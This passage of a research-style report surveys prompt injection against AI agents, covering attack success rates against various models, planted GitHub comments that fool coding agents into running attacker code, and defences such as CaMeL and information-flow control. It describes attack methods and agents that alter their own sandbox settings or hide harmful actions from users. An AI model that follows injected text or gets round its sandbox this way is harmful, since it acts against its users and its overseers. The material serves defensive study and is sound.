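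Of the 51 applications, 17 were vulnerable. Sixteen let the researchers run code, and one let them run their own database queries. An attacker could have gained continuing control of the server in 14 cases, and also full administrator rights in four of those. Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks needed no special tricks.

The researchers chose applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so the result does not mean that a third of all applications built on language models were vulnerable. The figure may also understate the danger among applications that ran model-written code, because 13 of the 34 failures were in applications that malfunctioned and ten were in applications that could not run code. Twenty applications passed the test with hashes and similar problems, and 16 of the 51 ran the researchers' commands.

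Only two of the applications that resisted had a protective measure that the researchers could identify as the reason. Both ran the model's code in the user's browser, so a user who typed an attack would run it on their own computer. This works well against typed attacks but would help less if the malicious text came from a web page. The victim's browser would then run a stranger's code, although browsers restrict what such code can reach.

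Attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications with public source code, compared with three of the other 27. Public code helped the researchers plan their attacks, but it also let them confirm that an application used a vulnerable function before they chose it as a target. For the other applications, they had to guess from descriptions, and nine of those applications turned out to be unable to run code.

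The study grew from six frameworks to 11, but the number of applications tested did not change. The tests therefore provide no evidence about applications built with the frameworks added later, such as MetaGPT.

All of the attacks on applications used typed prompts, so the researchers could read each reply and try again on the same target. Positive Security's imagined attacker would not have had this advantage, because someone who plants text on a web page has to prepare it in advance and may never learn why it failed.

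A typed attack can still harm other users. On a copy of one application that they ran themselves, the researchers changed the program so that it secretly recorded the OpenAI keys of later users. The application kept working normally, so those users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### BabyAGI, AgentGPT and SuperAGI

There appears to be no published demonstration of a web page taking control of BabyAGI, AgentGPT or SuperAGI in the way Positive Security took control of Auto-GPT. Liu and colleagues tested none of the three.

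The original BabyAGI gave attackers little to exploit, because an injected instruction could have corrupted its task list but could not have run a program. Versions that people extended with web access and other tools would have been more exposed.

AgentGPT let people start an agent from a website, and SuperAGI was an open-source framework to which developers could add tools. Their exposure to prompt injection would have depended on the agent's tools. An agent that could read web pages and run code would have had both abilities used in the attack on Auto-GPT. If the code ran on the provider's server, the provider would have been at risk as well as the user.

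The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that these programs were safe. Positive Security's payload was specific to Auto-GPT, so someone would have had to do similar work to attack each of the others, and they had fewer users, which made that work less worthwhile.

The table compares the published cases with Auto-GPT.

| Framework or application | Source of the attacker's text | Dangerous operation | What the testers showed |
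|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | Planted in a web page | Running Python | Attacker's code ran in the container and, on some installations, on the host |
| Test application by Greshake and colleagues | Planted in web pages and emails | Searching, fetching instructions and sending email, all simulated | The model followed the planted text, with no measured success rate |
| LangChain's LLMMathChain | Typed | Running model-written Python | Code execution |
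| LangChain's PALChain | Typed | Running model-written Python | Code execution |
| LangChain's APIChain | Typed | Requesting a web address written by the model | The application fetched an address chosen by the testers |
| LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain | Typed | Running a database query written by the model | The testers' own query ran |
| PandasAI | Typed | Running model-written Python in a sandbox | Escape from the sandbox and code execution |
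| MetaGPT | Typed | Running model-written Python | Code execution |
| 17 web applications | Typed | Running model-written code or database queries | Code execution in 16, SQL injection in one |
| BabyAGI, original version | No known case | None, since it only planned tasks | No known attack |
| AgentGPT and SuperAGI | No known case | Depends on the agent's tools | No known attack |

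## Was the fault in amateur code or in the model?

Volunteers wrote Auto-GPT quickly, and their code had bugs. One explanation of the 2023 attack is that the code was careless and a professional team would have prevented it. The other is that the language model could not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text written by someone else, in which case any agent built on such a model had the same weakness.

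If careless code was to blame, agents from large companies should resist planted instructions, and putting the same model in better software should bring most of the improvement. If the model was to blame, those agents should fail in the same way, though perhaps less often as companies train their models to resist, and changing the model should help more than changing the software.

Auto-GPT's container, file name and console flaws and its weak shell filter were ordinary programming mistakes. GPT-4 also followed instructions it read on a web page, which was not a programming mistake, and no patch changed that behavior.

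The volunteers deliberately let one model both read web pages and run programs, so that design was neither a bug nor a failure of the model. Companies have since made the same decision for their own coding agents, which makes those agents a fair test of whether amateur code was at fault.

### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan AI, a security company, invited the public to attack 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, for prizes worth $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight.

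Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant had to write a marketing email that made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply.

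The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Every model failed some of the time, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Participants could only write text for the model to read and did not need a bad file path or a misconfigured container, so careless code around the model cannot explain their successes.

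These rates are much lower than the 90% that Positive Security reported for Auto-GPT, but the two figures measure different things. Positive Security tested a finished payload after a day of improving it, while the competition's rates include every failed idea along the way. Repeating successful attacks gives a better comparison. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked once worked again on the same model. Finding a working attack on these models was much harder than in 2023, but a working attack was still fairly reliable.

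The published rates are also lower because they count an attack only if the model conceals it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official figure. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the other criteria only 23.7% of the time, so its published rate implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Positive Security's attack did not depend on what Auto-GPT told the user afterwards, so these higher figures are closer to what Auto-GPT's users faced.

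Other features of the competition favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation beforehand, knew which action they had to cause, watched the model's reply and could try again as often as they liked. The organisers also had vendors turn off the separate filters that normally screen a model's input and output. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. The conditions support that description, but the rates may understate what skilled attackers can do, because they average over everyone who took part, including beginners.

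Careful engineering explains some of the differences between models, but the engineering that mattered was in the training. General ability did not explain the differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

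Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and Anthropic's models ranked best. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because the participants did not know which model they were attacking and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models.

These figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. In 2024, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues published InjecAgent, a fixed set of tests in which planted instructions succeeded 24% of the time against an agent using GPT-4. InjecAgent did not adapt its attacks to the model's replies, and it used different tasks, so the fall from 24% to 0.5% does not mean that models became 48 times safer.

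Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5 several times since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The card's summary doesn't give success rates or explain whether attackers could adapt, so it supports a claim of progress but not an estimate of the remaining risk. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The comparison does not cover the two models Anthropic announced that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

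### Planted comments on GitHub

The competition tested models in prepared scenarios. In July 2026, researchers attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three finished products that programmers use every day. All three can read outside material and run commands on a programmer's computer, as Auto-GPT could.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common task. A programmer has an error that people are discussing on a project's public GitHub page, and wants an agent to fix it. Because anyone can comment there, the programmer asks the agent to apply the fix recommended by one of the project's maintainers. The agent retrieves the comments along with their authors' names, and normally refuses to run a command suggested by a stranger.

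The researchers posted a comment containing text that looked like the end of that comment and the start of another from a maintainer. GitHub still recorded it as a single comment from a stranger, but the model interpreted it as two, treated the command in the second as the maintainer's recommendation, and generated a request to run it. In all three products, the attacker's code ran on the programmer's computer.

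By default, each product asked the programmer to approve the command before running it. But the model had already mistaken the command for the maintainer's fix, and described it that way in its explanation. A programmer who relied on that explanation, without checking the GitHub page for the real author, had little reason to refuse.

Willison's imitation conversation and Positive Security's attack on the summariser both imitated the text that normally surrounds outside material. In the newer attack, the agent kept doing what the programmer had asked, but with false information about who had written what. The attack did not tell the model to abandon the user's task.

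This attack is strong evidence against blaming careless code. The software had taken the standard precaution of marking the quotation marks inside the comment as part of the text. This works for ordinary programs because they follow the format's rules exactly, but the model treated the marked quotation marks as the boundary of a new comment. In tests on six models, attacks of this kind succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time on data in JSON format, and between 33.3% and 100% on descriptions of web pages.

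The researchers also compared the new attack with ordinary planted instructions on agents that had recent defences. The ordinary instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and the false data up to 50%. The defences stopped nearly all the planted instructions, but the agents could still be confused about where text came from.

The software around the model could still affect whether an attack worked. In a related attack, the researchers wrote a false product review that made web agents press a "Buy Now" button when they tried to load more reviews. It worked on three agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, because they numbered the buttons on a page in order, so an attacker could predict the numbers. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each button a random label. The random labels blocked this attack without making the model any better at recognising a false review.

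These were proofs of concept, so they show that the attacks can work on each product, but not how often a real attacker would succeed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

### Changing the model and the software separately

A more direct way to divide the blame between code and model is to run several models in several agents and compare the results. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex, each with three models from developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI. In one set of tests, AgentDyn, an agent encounters planted instructions while shopping, using GitHub or handling everyday tasks. The researchers used 56 of these cases for their final measurements.

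They first ran AgentDyn's published attacks. They then made one attempt at each case using attacks that an automated system had developed by experimenting on similar cases.

| Model | Published attacks, Claude Code | Published attacks, Codex | Developed attacks, Claude Code | Developed attacks, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 7% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2% | 4% | 18% | 9% |
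| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 11% | 38% | 41% |

With the published attacks, the average across both agents was about 3% for Kimi, 4% for MiniMax and 17% for DeepSeek. The average across the three models was about 11% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. Both the model and the agent seem to matter, but changing the model had the larger effect, as the second explanation predicts.

The developed attacks give a less fair comparison of the software because the system that attacked Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, while the one that attacked Codex ran on GPT-5.5. A difference between the two agents could therefore come from the attacker. The developed attacks do show how much a fixed set of attacks can understate the danger. Kimi in Claude Code failed against one published attack in 56 and against ten developed ones.

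With only 56 cases, each success moves a rate by almost two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The experiment also compared two professional agents. Including software as loosely built as Auto-GPT might have widened the gap, especially if the experiment had measured how much damage followed an injection instead of whether the injection worked.

### OpenClaw, a hobbyist successor

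OpenClaw is the closest recent counterpart to Auto-GPT. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025, and it gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of taking its present name in January 2026. Users send it requests through messaging apps. It can read their files, operate a browser and run commands on their computers, using a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer. Amateur code is a problem in OpenClaw too, as would be expected if it was the main problem in 2023.

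Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted them by the part of the system they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central server that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
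| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of these are mistakes that programmers made long before language models. The connections to messaging apps, for example, repeatedly identified a sender by details that the sender could change. OpenClaw checked the text of each command against a list of permitted commands, and attackers found several ways to write a forbidden command so that it passed, much as they had with Auto-GPT's command lists. The strength of OpenClaw's container also depended on how the user configured it.

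Ordinary flaws like these can make prompt injection unnecessary. *ASTELD* (2026) reports estimates that more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet and that attackers could run code on over 15,000 of them through known flaws.

The table's figure of 2.3% understates the model's share of OpenClaw's security problems, because OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a permission rule or a sandbox. A report that text on a web page had caused the model to misuse a command it was allowed to run would not normally qualify. The advisories are therefore a fairly good record of ordinary bugs, but they barely reflect the model's susceptibility to prompt injection. The same was true of Auto-GPT's CVE records in 2023.

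Academic surveys can have the opposite bias. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on an agent's use of tools to a single cause, misplaced trust in the content the agent receives. But its search largely excluded vendors' advisories, where most ordinary bugs appear, and one person classified the papers. Neither this finding nor the 2.3% figure can show how much of the danger comes from the code and how much from the model.

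Individual advisories are more informative because they show how the two causes combine. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* described a flaw that let the model permanently change settings that only the user should control, including the rules for its own sandbox. To exploit it, an attacker had to inject instructions into a model with access to the settings tool. Different programmers had also left Auto-GPT's restrictions where the agent could change them, and in 2023 Positive Security's program escaped the container by rewriting the file that set it up.

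Bugs can also make an injection more convincing. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), OpenClaw presented less-trusted output from background programs to the model as trusted system messages. Even a model trained perfectly to obey system messages and ignore instructions in untrusted text would have been deceived, because the software had mislabeled the output. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* describes another case, in which someone without an account could write text into OpenClaw's logs. That text could affect a model only when a user asked it to help interpret the logs.

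Independent tests also found that OpenClaw could make an injection persist longer than it would with the model alone. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) summarises an experiment with models that were very good at resisting a single injected message. Attacks that left text in OpenClaw's configuration files succeeded 95.5% of the time against the same models, because the defences did not track who had written the text. The paper also summarises an experiment in which agents withstood an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios, and indirect prompt injection was among the hardest to stop.

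*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested several related programs, including AutoClaw. It reports success rates of about 29% for attacks that altered AutoClaw's long-term memory and 41% for attacks that used its permissions to reach connected services. The test conditions differ too much to rank these programs against Claude Code or Codex.

OpenClaw's record and the tests of professional agents together suggest that an attacker can give an agent orders because of how the model handles text, and that much of what happens next depends on the surrounding code. In 2023 that code gave the attacker a route to the host, but better code would not have made GPT-4 ignore the attacker's instructions on the page.

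### How small success rates add up

Even if each attack has only a 0.5% or 1% chance of success, the risk grows as an agent meets more attacks. If *p* is the chance that one malicious page succeeds and the outcomes are independent, the agent resists all *n* pages with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 100, the agent resists all the pages with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63%. The table applies the same formula to the lowest and highest rates from the competition.

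| Success rate per malicious page | 10 malicious pages | 100 malicious pages | 1,000 malicious pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

*n* counts only malicious pages. Most pages an agent reads are harmless, and one person may never encounter a hundred that contain attacks. The larger numbers are more realistic for a company whose agent has many users, or for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only one of them to have a vulnerable agent.

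Independence means that success or failure on one page doesn't change the chance of success on the next. Real attacks often break this assumption because attackers reuse their own texts and copy each other's. Suppose that one attack text in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never work. Someone who picks a text at random and puts it on 100 pages has a 1% chance of succeeding on all of them and otherwise succeeds on none. The chance of at least one success is then 1%, compared with 63% if the pages were independent, although the average number of successes is one in both cases.

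The competition results suggest some clustering of this kind. In 63 nearly identical attacks, participants told the model that it was inside a simulation and presented false controls for it. Variations on that text worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, despite about 12,000 attempts on that model overall. The 0.5% average combines tasks on which the chance of success may be close to zero with others on which it is much higher.

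The formula can also underestimate the user's risk, because attackers can test a text before they publish it. The best estimate of *p* is then closer to the success rate for repeated attacks than to the rate for all attempts. Repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time against the Claude and GPT models, but they used the same task and conversation as the original attack. A real user's conversation would be different, which would probably lower the rate, though the competition did not measure by how much.

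## Could a different design have prevented the attack?

A different design could have prevented the attack if the user only wanted a summary. A framework can keep a web page's text away from the model that chooses commands, so the attack fails even if the page completely deceives the model that reads it. This design does not rely on training the model to resist injection, which still lets some attacks succeed. However, the agent can no longer do tasks in which the page has to determine what happens next.

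### Two models, only one with tools

On 25 April 2023, two months before Positive Security published its attack, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A "privileged" model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

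His example was a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so without showing the email to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

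If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text. The privileged model can delete messages, but it receives only the names of two variables. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

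Auto-GPT already had half of this design, since its summariser could not run commands, but the framework passed the summariser's output straight to the model that could. In his post, Willison warned against chaining models this way, because a model that reads a malicious instruction may repeat it in its output.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A malicious email could still make the assistant write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

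Positive Security concluded that the proposal could not work for Auto-GPT, because the program's core idea was to let each command's output influence the next action. A model that sees only `$VAR1` in place of a command's output cannot use search results to choose which page to open, or use an error message to fix the code it wrote.

The objection holds for Auto-GPT as a whole, but not for every task people gave it. Summarizing a document, for example, doesn't require such feedback. Researchers have since built more elaborate versions of Willison's idea, and their tests give some indication of how many tasks need that feedback.

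### A plan that the page cannot change

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. In plan-then-execute, one of its six designs, the model lists its actions before the framework fetches anything, and the framework carries out only those actions.

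Suppose a user asks such an agent to summarise a page and save the summary, and the page contains Positive Security's hidden instruction.

1. The planning model receives the request and the list of commands, but not the page. It plans to open the page, have a model without tools summarise it, and save the result as `summary.txt`.
2. The framework opens the page and passes its text to the model without tools.
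3. The injection works perfectly, and that model returns the attacker's program instead of a summary.
4. The framework saves the program in `summary.txt` and stops, because the plan has no more steps.

The user gets a useless summary, but the attacker's code never runs. Ordinary software enforces this plan, unlike the one Auto-GPT printed. The saved file is still dangerous because an agent might read `summary.txt` during a later task and act on it, so the framework has to record that the file's contents came from an untrusted source.

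Suppose the user asks the agent to follow the set-up instructions on a page. The planning model cannot list the steps, because only the page contains them. It could plan to show the instructions to the user, which is safe but leaves the user to do the work. It could plan to run whatever commands the page contains, but then the page's author would write every command and the fixed plan would give no protection. Or the developer could limit the page's author to choosing from a short list, such as five approved packages to install. That would handle common cases but fail on any page that needed something else.

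Better models would not remove this difficulty. An honest set-up page and a malicious one both contain commands, and the user has asked the agent to run them. Even a model that perfectly distinguished the user's instructions from other people's text would run the malicious commands, because the user told it to follow the page. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust the page's author.

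The six designs differ in how much influence they leave to outside text.

| Design | How it works | What outside text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of actions in advance | The content that passes between actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
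| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by variable name | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the framework reads any data | The values the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The framework removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer, if retrieved data contain an injection |

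The last design mainly protects a company against its own users, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the designs to ten kinds of agent and described what each would lose, but did not measure what share of tasks each could still complete. The closest to Auto-GPT is a coding assistant that reads online documentation, installs packages and publishes changes to code. In their safest version, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a rigid description of the available functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the assistant also loses every explanation and example.

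More broadly, "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, which supports Positive Security's view. The paper recommends building agents for particular jobs instead, whereas Auto-GPT was designed to be as general as possible.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

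Even when an assistant's plan is fixed, an attacker can still change the details that fill it in. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes this flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found in his proposal. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes from their last meeting. The quarantined model reads the notes, and if an attacker has planted text there, it may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the user's plan but sends the document to the attacker's address.

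Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before it has seen any outside data.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
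3. The interpreter records the source of each value and who may read it. An address taken from an email carries the email's record with it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a policy. It might send a message to a known address without asking, and ask the user about an unknown one.

In CaMeL, outside text cannot add a step to the program, and a value cannot go anywhere the policy forbids. Ordinary code enforces these guarantees, so they hold even if an injection succeeds against the quarantined model. They do not make the values true, so a malicious email can still cause a misleading summary. They also depend on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, acknowledges this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first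 system with credible guarantees, but he was nervous about asking ordinary people to think about security policies at all.

In Auto-GPT, a suitable policy would block the execution of any code derived from a web page. It would also have to track that code when it was saved to a file, because in version 0.4.0 the command that ran the program contained only its filename.

### Information-flow control: reading costs the agent its powers

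CaMeL requires a complete program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the step-by-step loop Auto-GPT used. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one showing whether the source is trusted and the other showing who may read the data.

The labels carry over when the agent combines data. Anything made from a trusted text and an untrusted one is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

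A turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The planning model, which starts with only trusted text in its context, requests a tool.
2. If the result contains untrusted parts, the framework stores them in variables and shows the model their names. Trusted parts remain visible, which gives the model more to work with than Willison's design would.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The extracted text keeps the untrusted label.
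4. The model can also open a variable and read it. From then on, the whole context counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. It permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the request came from a trusted context. It permits a message only if every recipient may read the contents.

An Auto-GPT built this way could have read the attacker's page in full, but could not have run Python afterwards in the same context. It could still have chosen each action based on the last result, but would have lost access to dangerous actions once it had read untrusted text.

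FIDES can recover some of them. The quarantined model can answer a question with a yes or no, which is too short to carry an injected instruction. An assistant could ask whether any of three emails contains a meeting request and, if the answer is yes, create a calendar entry from details it never reads. An attacker could still cause a false entry, but could not make the assistant take a different action. This helps very little with set-up instructions, because a yes or no cannot describe how to install a program.

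The guarantee covers direct flows of data but not everything an observer might infer. If an agent emails a client only when the client's account is overdrawn, the email's arrival reveals the overdraft even if the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property, known as explicit secrecy, because a rule against all such inferences would forbid too much. The guarantee also assumes correct labels, since a stranger's web page labelled as trusted would have as much influence over the agent as the user does.

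### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent.

With its checks on, FIDES stopped every real attack that Costa and colleagues tried, while 152 succeeded against an undefended agent. Across the four settings, GPT-4o completed an average of about 84% of tasks without protection and 50% with FIDES. The 8% gain in completed tasks reported in the paper's summary is relative to a simpler agent under the same checks, not an unprotected one. The loss was smaller with o1, a stronger reasoning model, because it handled the variables better.

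Many of the failures were intentional. Like the set-up page request, several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the payments and account changes that followed. The tests treated these files as untrusted because AgentDojo's attacks could appear in them, even though the files were harmless in ordinary runs.

Published figures for CaMeL's task completion differ widely. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reported that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the same 97 tasks (30%), though none of 629 attacks succeeded against it. SecureClaw's own defence completed 59 tasks but let a few attacks through.

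The set-up may explain part of that gap. CaMeL's planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs the output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to reach reasonable results. The original tests supplied them. Anyone adapting CaMeL could easily weaken it by leaving them out, and developers of a competing defence have little reason to spend time tuning it.

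AgentDojo is also an easy test of Positive Security's objection, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Paying the bill in a named file, for instance, always means reading the file and then sending money. Costa and colleagues used a broader definition and counted over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as dependent on what the agent finds. AgentDyn's 60 tasks all require a change of plan and include helpful third-party instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

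On those tasks, CaMeL completed none with any of the four models tested. It also let no attacks through.

| System | Tests | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, run by its developers | AgentDojo | 77% | 84% undefended |
| CaMeL, adapted for *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | 50% | 84% undefended |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 0% | 10–60% undefended |
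| DRIFT | AgentDyn | 12–37% | 10–60% undefended |

This is the clearest support for the objection, although the test is extreme. Li and colleagues chose only the kind of tasks that a fixed program handles worst. Some of them also developed DRIFT, a competing system that lets an agent revise its plan if a checking model agrees. DRIFT preserved more of the agent's usefulness, but between 0.8% and 5.9% of attacks succeeded. Letting a model decide which changes of plan are legitimate again gives attackers a model they can try to deceive.

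Filtering out instructions did no better. When Li and colleagues added a detector made by the company ProtectAI, GPT-4o's task completion rate fell from 53% to zero, because the detector could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

Protection can also make an agent use more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while a FIDES-style design added 29.6 times. The FIDES-style design added so many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

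Positive Security was right that the dual-model design would have made Auto-GPT a different kind of tool. But the user in its demonstration asked for a summary, and a fixed plan would have protected that user with almost no downside. A framework could have used fixed plans for tasks that allow them and shown a warning for other tasks.

### Limits on dangerous combinations

A simpler approach is to restrict which powers one agent can have at the same time, without changing how the model reasons. On 16 June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect the user's private data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents the theft.

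Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, broadened the idea. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Auto-GPT's default commands gave it everything on both lists.

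| Power | Default commands in version 0.4.2 |
|---|---|
| Read untrusted text | `google`, `browse_website`, `get_text_summary`, `get_hyperlinks` |
| Reach private data | `read_file`, `list_files`, `execute_python_code`, `execute_python_file` |
| Communicate externally | `browse_website`, `get_text_summary`, `get_hyperlinks`, `execute_python_code`, `execute_python_file` |
| Change files or run programs | The file-writing and deleting commands, `execute_python_code`, `execute_python_file` |

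The web commands could both bring text in and send data out, because the model chose the address and could include a secret in it. The two Python commands appear in three of the four rows. Removing `read_file` would have achieved little while a Python program could open the same files. Applying either rule to an agent that runs code therefore requires checking what the code can reach, not what the commands are called.

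The lethal trifecta rule covers data theft but not code execution. An Auto-GPT with no private files and no keys would have satisfied it, yet an attacker could still have used the agent to run programs on the victim's computer, delete work or attack other machines.

The Rule of Two partly covers code execution, since running a program counts as changing things. It still lets an agent read web pages and run code unsupervised, as long as the agent can access nothing sensitive. That is reasonable for an empty container, but it would have wrongly reassured someone who had built Auto-GPT from source, because the start-up file was writable. Auto-GPT's default mode also technically satisfied the rule, since the user approved each command, but continuous mode broke it.

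### Confinement for a deceived agent

Confinement is designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and it limits what the attacker's program can then do. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a current example. By default, the commands it runs can write only to the project folder and some temporary folders, and cannot access the internet. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply to any program the model starts, including one an attacker wrote. Codex asks the user before it runs a command that would exceed the limits.

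Blocking the network would have broken Positive Security's attack early. The short program on the page could not have downloaded the second program, so the attacker would have had to put the whole attack on the page and rely on GPT-4 to copy it exactly. Sending out a stolen OpenAI key would also have been much harder.

The limit on folders would have helped less, because Auto-GPT's start-up file was in the project folder, which a coding agent needs to change. Codex keeps a few sensitive parts of that folder read-only, including its own settings, but it has to leave the project's code writable. An injected change to that code can take effect when the programmer later runs the project outside the sandbox, much as the altered start-up file took effect when Auto-GPT restarted.

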